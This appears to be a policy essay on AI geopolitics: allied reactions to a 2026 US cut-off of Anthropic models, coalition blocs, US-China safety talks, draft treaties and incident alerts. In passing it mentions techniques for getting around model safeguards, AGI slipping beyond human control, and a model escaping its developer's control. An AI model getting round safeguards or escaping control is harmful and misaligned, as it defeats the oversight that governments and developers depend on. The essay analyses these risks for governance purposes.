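The best baseline is CSET's survey from around 2020, when most allied officials still trusted the United States as a partner on AI. Later polls cover the public rather than officials. The Pew Research Center found that 34 per cent of Canadians had a favourable view of the United States in spring 2025, down from 54 per cent a year earlier. In a European Council on Foreign Relations survey that November, only 16 per cent of EU citizens regarded the United States as an ally. Both polls came before the model cut-off, and companies may still prefer Claude even if their employees dislike Trump.

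Sovereignty programmes are weaker evidence of the cut-off's effect than they seem. *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) counts some 135 publicly funded sovereign AI projects in 46 countries, but governments had started many of them before the directive, for reasons that include jobs and national prestige. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) notes that the European Commission proposed its technological sovereignty package at the beginning of June and that Canada published an AI strategy promising new alliances in the week before the directive. The cut-off may still have increased support for these plans.

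Procurement is a better test because it costs money, and the results are mixed. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reports that French and German intelligence agencies are working with European companies. Germany passed over Palantir for its military software, but Poland chose Palantir five months after the cut-off.

Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected internet traffic. He compares the two episodes and recalls that European distrust lasted for years, while the EU's top court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Despite this distrust, Europeans bought more from American cloud companies because the local alternatives were worse. According to Synergy Research Group, European companies' share of their home cloud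 market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022.

AI buyers have a better alternative than cloud customers had. The security experts who wrote to the White House said Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best American ones. Anyone can download such a model and run it without permission from Washington or Beijing. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict controls push customers towards foreign products, even inferior ones. That is a real danger for ordinary business uses, though few allied governments would trust a Chinese model to defend a power grid.

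### The American case and the reply

A government that learns of a dangerous flaw may have only hours to act. If it had to wait for the six other G7 governments, an attacker could use the flaw first. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". Christakis concedes that European officials who received a similar credible warning would also have come under pressure to act.

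But the United States can tell its allies without waiting for their consent. American officials spent much of 12 June on the phone with Anthropic, and they could have called British and Canadian officials too. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It was therefore one of the few outside bodies that could have checked the Amazon report quickly, but the directive barred the institute's foreign staff from the model.

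Nationality was also a poor indicator of who posed a danger. The directive applied to a French hospital's security team but not to an American criminal. A former US official quoted by Christakis called it "absurd" to allow advanced chip exports to China while stopping Canadians in the United States from using a leading model.

Washington's supporters can also point to unequal burdens. American companies paid to develop these models, and the United States supplies most of NATO's military power, so it might reasonably expect the final say. Allies can answer that they have given up sales to China at American request, and that American AI also depends on their supplies.

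Nobody seriously disputes that a state may control technology developed on its territory, but the US government also wants other countries to build their economies on American AI. Kerry argues that it cannot do this while refusing foreigners the best models. A buyer would want to know in advance when it might lose access, and Rasser (2026) points out in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no trusted, standard process for deciding when to withdraw it.

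### Consultation, guarantees and mutual dependence

A duty to consult would have to allow for emergencies. Members might agree to give three days' notice before restricting an ally's access. In an emergency, a member would act first but notify its allies the same day, explain its reasons within two days, and review the decision with them after two weeks. On this timetable, allies would have known the reasons by 14 June, the day before the G7 summit opened. The review would have fallen on 26 June, when Washington decided which organisations could have Mythos 5 back. The rule would have given allies a hearing before Americans alone regained access, though it would not have prevented the cut-off.

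Members would also need to agree on what counts as an emergency. Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for judging techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The scale rates each technique by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first criterion. Governments would want their own testers to assign the scores, since developers have a reason to give low ones.

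Guaranteed access is more ambitious. In Évian the G7 leaders discussed exempting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. The letter of 26 June shows that this is easy to arrange, because it exempted a list of named organisations from the licence requirement. In July Washington also let approved entities in the UAE import advanced processors without a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee cites reported warnings from Commerce Department staff that China might obtain the technology. Given that precedent, it is hard to argue that Britain's or Canada's cyber agencies are too risky to exempt.

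However, if one official can write a list, another can withdraw it. The EU was still asking for Mythos on 2 July, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), and in September the White House asked developers to temporarily withhold new models from British testers. A law would be harder to withdraw. Congress has already exempted Britain and Australia from most arms-export licensing under AUKUS, and could create a similar exemption for allied cyber agencies that meet set security standards. Buyers can also protect themselves by keeping an older model ready. In June, customers who could switch to Opus 4.8 lost some capability but kept working.

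Mutual dependence could deter a cut-off if the threatened response is believable. Suppose, in invented units, that a cut-off is worth 2 to Washington. Allies threaten to withhold EUV machines, which would harm the United States by 10, but American officials see only a 10 per cent chance that they would do it. The expected harm is 1, less than the gain from the cut-off, so the threat fails. An automatic response that did only 3 units of harm would succeed. Allied governments could, for instance, write contracts that let them stop paying and change suppliers if a US order interrupts service for more than a week. American developers would lose revenue, which would give them a strong reason to lobby against such orders.

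Commercial pressure seems to have helped in June. Rozenshtein observed then that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The ban also hurt American customers, because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals. That gave allies some protection that may not last. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals in case of further controls. Once developers can do this, Washington will be able to cut off allies without disrupting Americans' access.

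## Working with China on safety while building a bloc

Fairer terms among allies would do little good if the coalition pushed China and the United States into taking greater risks with AI. Critics of AI blocs often raise this objection, which covers several mechanisms. A coalition can trigger some of them without the others.

### How a bloc could add to the danger

Chinese developers who expect a bloc to leave them behind may skip safety tests to catch up, and American developers may do the same to stay ahead. But American companies already race one another, so a bloc only adds to that pressure. Denying China chips also slows Chinese developers, which may outweigh their extra motive to hurry.

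A bloc can also reduce contact between experts, because a government can cancel safety talks to show its anger when relations are bad. The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the Chinese side used them partly to protest against American restrictions. No second round took place before President Biden left office. In July 2024, China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

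Coalition members can inspect one another's data centres but not China's, where some of the most dangerous models may appear. The bloc did not create this problem, because nobody was inspecting Chinese laboratories before it existed. But governments that had no say in the bloc's rules have less reason to follow them.

A state that expects to fall behind permanently may act while it still can, by stealing a model's weights, sabotaging data centres or, at worst, going to war. The larger the lead a bloc says it wants, the stronger this motive becomes. Amodei's image of medieval swordsmen facing US Marines may persuade allies to join, but Chinese planners can also read it. A coalition that only stockpiles gallium does not give China this motive.

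### If nobody can control the result

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, objects to the "entente" that Amodei proposed in 2024 mainly because of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he predicts that companies will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. If so, everyone loses, no matter who builds it first. He calls this a "suicide race", unlike an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser.

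Tegmark wants each country to adopt safety standards in its own interest instead. Companies could sell any "tool AI" that people can control, but would have to give numerical guarantees of safety before building AGI, much as nuclear reactor builders must show that a meltdown is extremely unlikely. The United States and China would then have reason to align their standards and press other countries to adopt them.

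His argument depends on how likely a loss of control is, and how much worse it would be than a Chinese victory. In an invented example, racing raises the chance of losing control from 10 to 20 per cent but also raises the democracies' chance of finishing first, if nobody loses control, from 50 to 80 per cent. If a Chinese victory counts as a loss of 1 and a loss of control as a loss of *L*, the expected loss is 0.1*L* + 0.45 with restraint and 0.2*L* + 0.16 with racing, so racing is better only if *L* is below 2.9. With these figures, someone who considers extinction only slightly worse than permanent dictatorship would race, while someone who considers it ten times worse would not.

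The case against the other half of the entente, denying chips to adversaries, is weaker because a coalition can deny them chips without racing to build AI itself.

### How much time a lead buys

Supporters of denial argue that a lead lets developers stop for safety work without being overtaken. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect the nearest Chinese company to catch up about six months into an American pause, and Dan Wang's estimate of the American lead is close to theirs. Six months is enough time to test a finished model or fix a known fault, but far too little to solve the control problem, which Scher and colleagues think may take decades.

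Several American companies share the lead in AI. If Anthropic paused alone, OpenAI or Google would overtake it long before a Chinese company did, so the US government would have to make them all pause together. Amodei's plan to let governments block unsafe models would give it the power to do that, unlike a coalition that only restricts China's access to chips.

### Ryan's case for inspection and legitimacy

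Ryan accepts Amodei's view of the risks but objects to the international half of his plan. An engineered disease would spread regardless of which governments belonged to the coalition. He therefore wants inspections wherever the risk lies, and rules that the countries at risk have helped to write. He notes that many developing countries have weak hospitals and cyberdefences, but that Amodei mentions these countries only as recipients of benefits. Ryan wants to follow the example of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which include rivals as well as friends.

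Ryan himself raises the best counterexample, which is that the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, after a decade of negotiation. He concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early, through a process in the UN General Assembly.

Inspection and legitimacy, however, probably need different bodies. Few countries have data centres large enough to train frontier models, so inspectors could start with the United States and China. Legitimacy requires many more, and an assembly of 193 countries will be slow. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also a poor precedent for inspecting the leading AI powers, because it does not oblige the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to open their weapons programmes to the IAEA. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other under separate treaties.

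### A draft treaty led by the two rivals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) until developers can build it safely. An executive council would run it, with the United States and China as the first members.

The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. A 100-day run on 500,000 Blackwell chips would take about 4,300 times that limit.

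Members would locate existing chips, track new ones, and let nobody keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. If an H100 does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the upper limit. But 100 hidden groups of that size, costing about $50 million in total, could reach it in 18 days if their owner found a way to link them efficiently. Inspectors would also have little idea how many chips to look for, since Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by more than a million H100 equivalents.

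The treaty would also ban some research on algorithms, and members would enforce this through interviews and whistleblowers. Enforcing this ban is harder than counting chips, because ideas can't be detected from electricity use.

Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that the political will does not yet exist. Their plan also lets members disrupt a dangerous project if other pressure fails, so it keeps some of the risk of attack that it is meant to reduce.

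Such a treaty would still need much of the same policy as a bloc. It would keep export controls on chips and chipmaking inputs, but mainly to stop countries outside the agreement from building superintelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have to enforce those controls, although none of them has a seat on the first council.

### Can middle powers set the rules?

Others hope that middle powers can act without waiting for Washington or Beijing. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa, opened by Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian scientist who oversees the International AI Safety Report. Some speakers wanted a new authority over AI companies, perhaps led by Canada. One policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacked the chips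 to back it up. Another speaker had met staff at American developers who wanted middle powers to step in. The meeting's rules barred BetaKit from naming either speaker, and this is second-hand evidence from people who favour the plan.

Middle powers can set conditions for selling AI in their markets, as the EU does, and test models, as Britain does. But neither gives them control over a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratories.

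France and Canada were among six countries that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who can convene governments but cannot make them accept inspectors, proposed an approach closer to Ryan's. Al Jazeera reported that he asked governments to develop a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight.

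### The test of November 2026

Bloc-building did not prevent the United States and China from discussing AI in November 2026. Ten Pax Silica governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. The next day, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI.

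China had objected to the declaration without threatening the meeting. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026* (2026), Mao called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "forming exclusive groupings". Asked whether China would raise the declaration with Trump, she said only that the two sides were in communication. The ministry had responded similarly in August to the draft American letter about "duplicative" initiatives, saying that each country could choose its own partners, according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). After the summit, the state-run Science and Technology Daily argued that the signatories' own companies would lose markets if China were excluded.

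The two governments had begun talking about AI before the declaration. On 24 September, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had just held their first AI dialogue, presumably meaning the first under Trump. The same day, Xi told Trump that the two countries should use their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other" (Xinhua, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). The two leaders then agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*), and the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

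In Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports as "minimum guardrails". Trump also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

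US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the most specific account. He said both sides agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. Udinmwen points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how this would work. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a written declaration that day, which promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more weapons than that agreement but is vaguer.

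These events show that a bloc's declaration and new chip controls need not stop the two leaders from discussing AI. China also signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, two weeks after the United States tightened its chip controls. But nobody knows what Xi would have accepted without the bloc, so the summit cannot show that the bloc did no harm or that American pressure helped. More dangerous models may give governments a reason both to shut rivals out and to talk to them, in which case neither policy caused the other. The bloc's declaration was also a mild test, because it imposed no immediate trade restrictions. The evidence would be much stronger if China admitted inspectors or promptly reported a serious incident while the controls were in place.

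### Arms control during the Cold War

The United States negotiated arms agreements with the Soviet Union while maintaining NATO and restricting technology exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom. The two countries set up a hotline in 1963 and limited strategic missiles and missile defences in 1972. In December 1987, the year of the Toshiba scandal, they signed a treaty that banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. A bloc can therefore keep its export controls and still secure inspections on its rival's territory.

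The record of bargaining from strength is mixed. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear bombs, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The 1972 limits came once the two arsenals were roughly equal. The 1987 treaty fits Amodei's view better. NATO began deploying new American missiles in Europe in 1983, and Soviet negotiators walked out. For more than a year, at one of the tensest points of the Cold War, the two sides held no nuclear arms talks. The Soviet negotiators returned in 1985 and eventually accepted a ban.

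AI would be harder to inspect than missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but they cannot show what a data centre is computing. AI is closer to biological weapons in this respect. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built a huge weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to find it. Arms negotiators also had years, which AI negotiators may not have.

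Trade controls and arms control were also easier to keep separate during the Cold War. CoCom withheld computers and machine tools from the Soviet bloc, while diplomats negotiated over missiles. The coalition now withholds AI chips, which a safety treaty would also limit, so any safety deal would probably reopen the argument about export controls.

### Designs that join a bloc to talks

A coalition can publish terms that any country may meet. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and a chip agreement under which countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. Members would first give each chip an identity number and register it, then record each change of owner and carry out random audits, and later build safeguards into the chips. Suppliers would have more leverage than in the nuclear trade. Belfield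 writes that many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each dual-use product that the nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59.

China could qualify under open terms, and a coalition that wants to stay ahead would then have to sell its rival the best chips or break its promise. Open terms therefore suit a coalition formed for safety, or a separate safety agreement alongside a closed bloc. Access to chips may also be a weaker reward than Belfield assumed in 2024. Bessent said China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 as it tried to build its own chips.

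Members can exempt safety work from their export controls. In December 1962 a Pentagon official publicly described electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt them. An exemption for AI might cover ways to test models, protect their weights and monitor agents. American export rules already exempt published research, so the new exemption would mainly help experts discuss unpublished work. It would also have let the foreign staff of Britain's AI Security Institute keep testing Fable 5 in June 2026.

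Officials would need a precise list of what is exempt, because some safety work also helps competitors or attackers. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and a full set of test questions on biological weapons could help someone build such weapons.

Shared incident alerts require the least from either side. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. For AI, Washington and Beijing would have to agree on which events require an alert, such as a model escaping its developer's control, and on who must receive the alert and how soon. The sender could describe what the system did and how to stop it without revealing how it works. If the signatories of the Paris Call used the same alert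 form, one report could serve both them and the two governments.

Somebody also has to answer when one government alerts the other about AI. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. When Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, they could settle who will answer such alerts.
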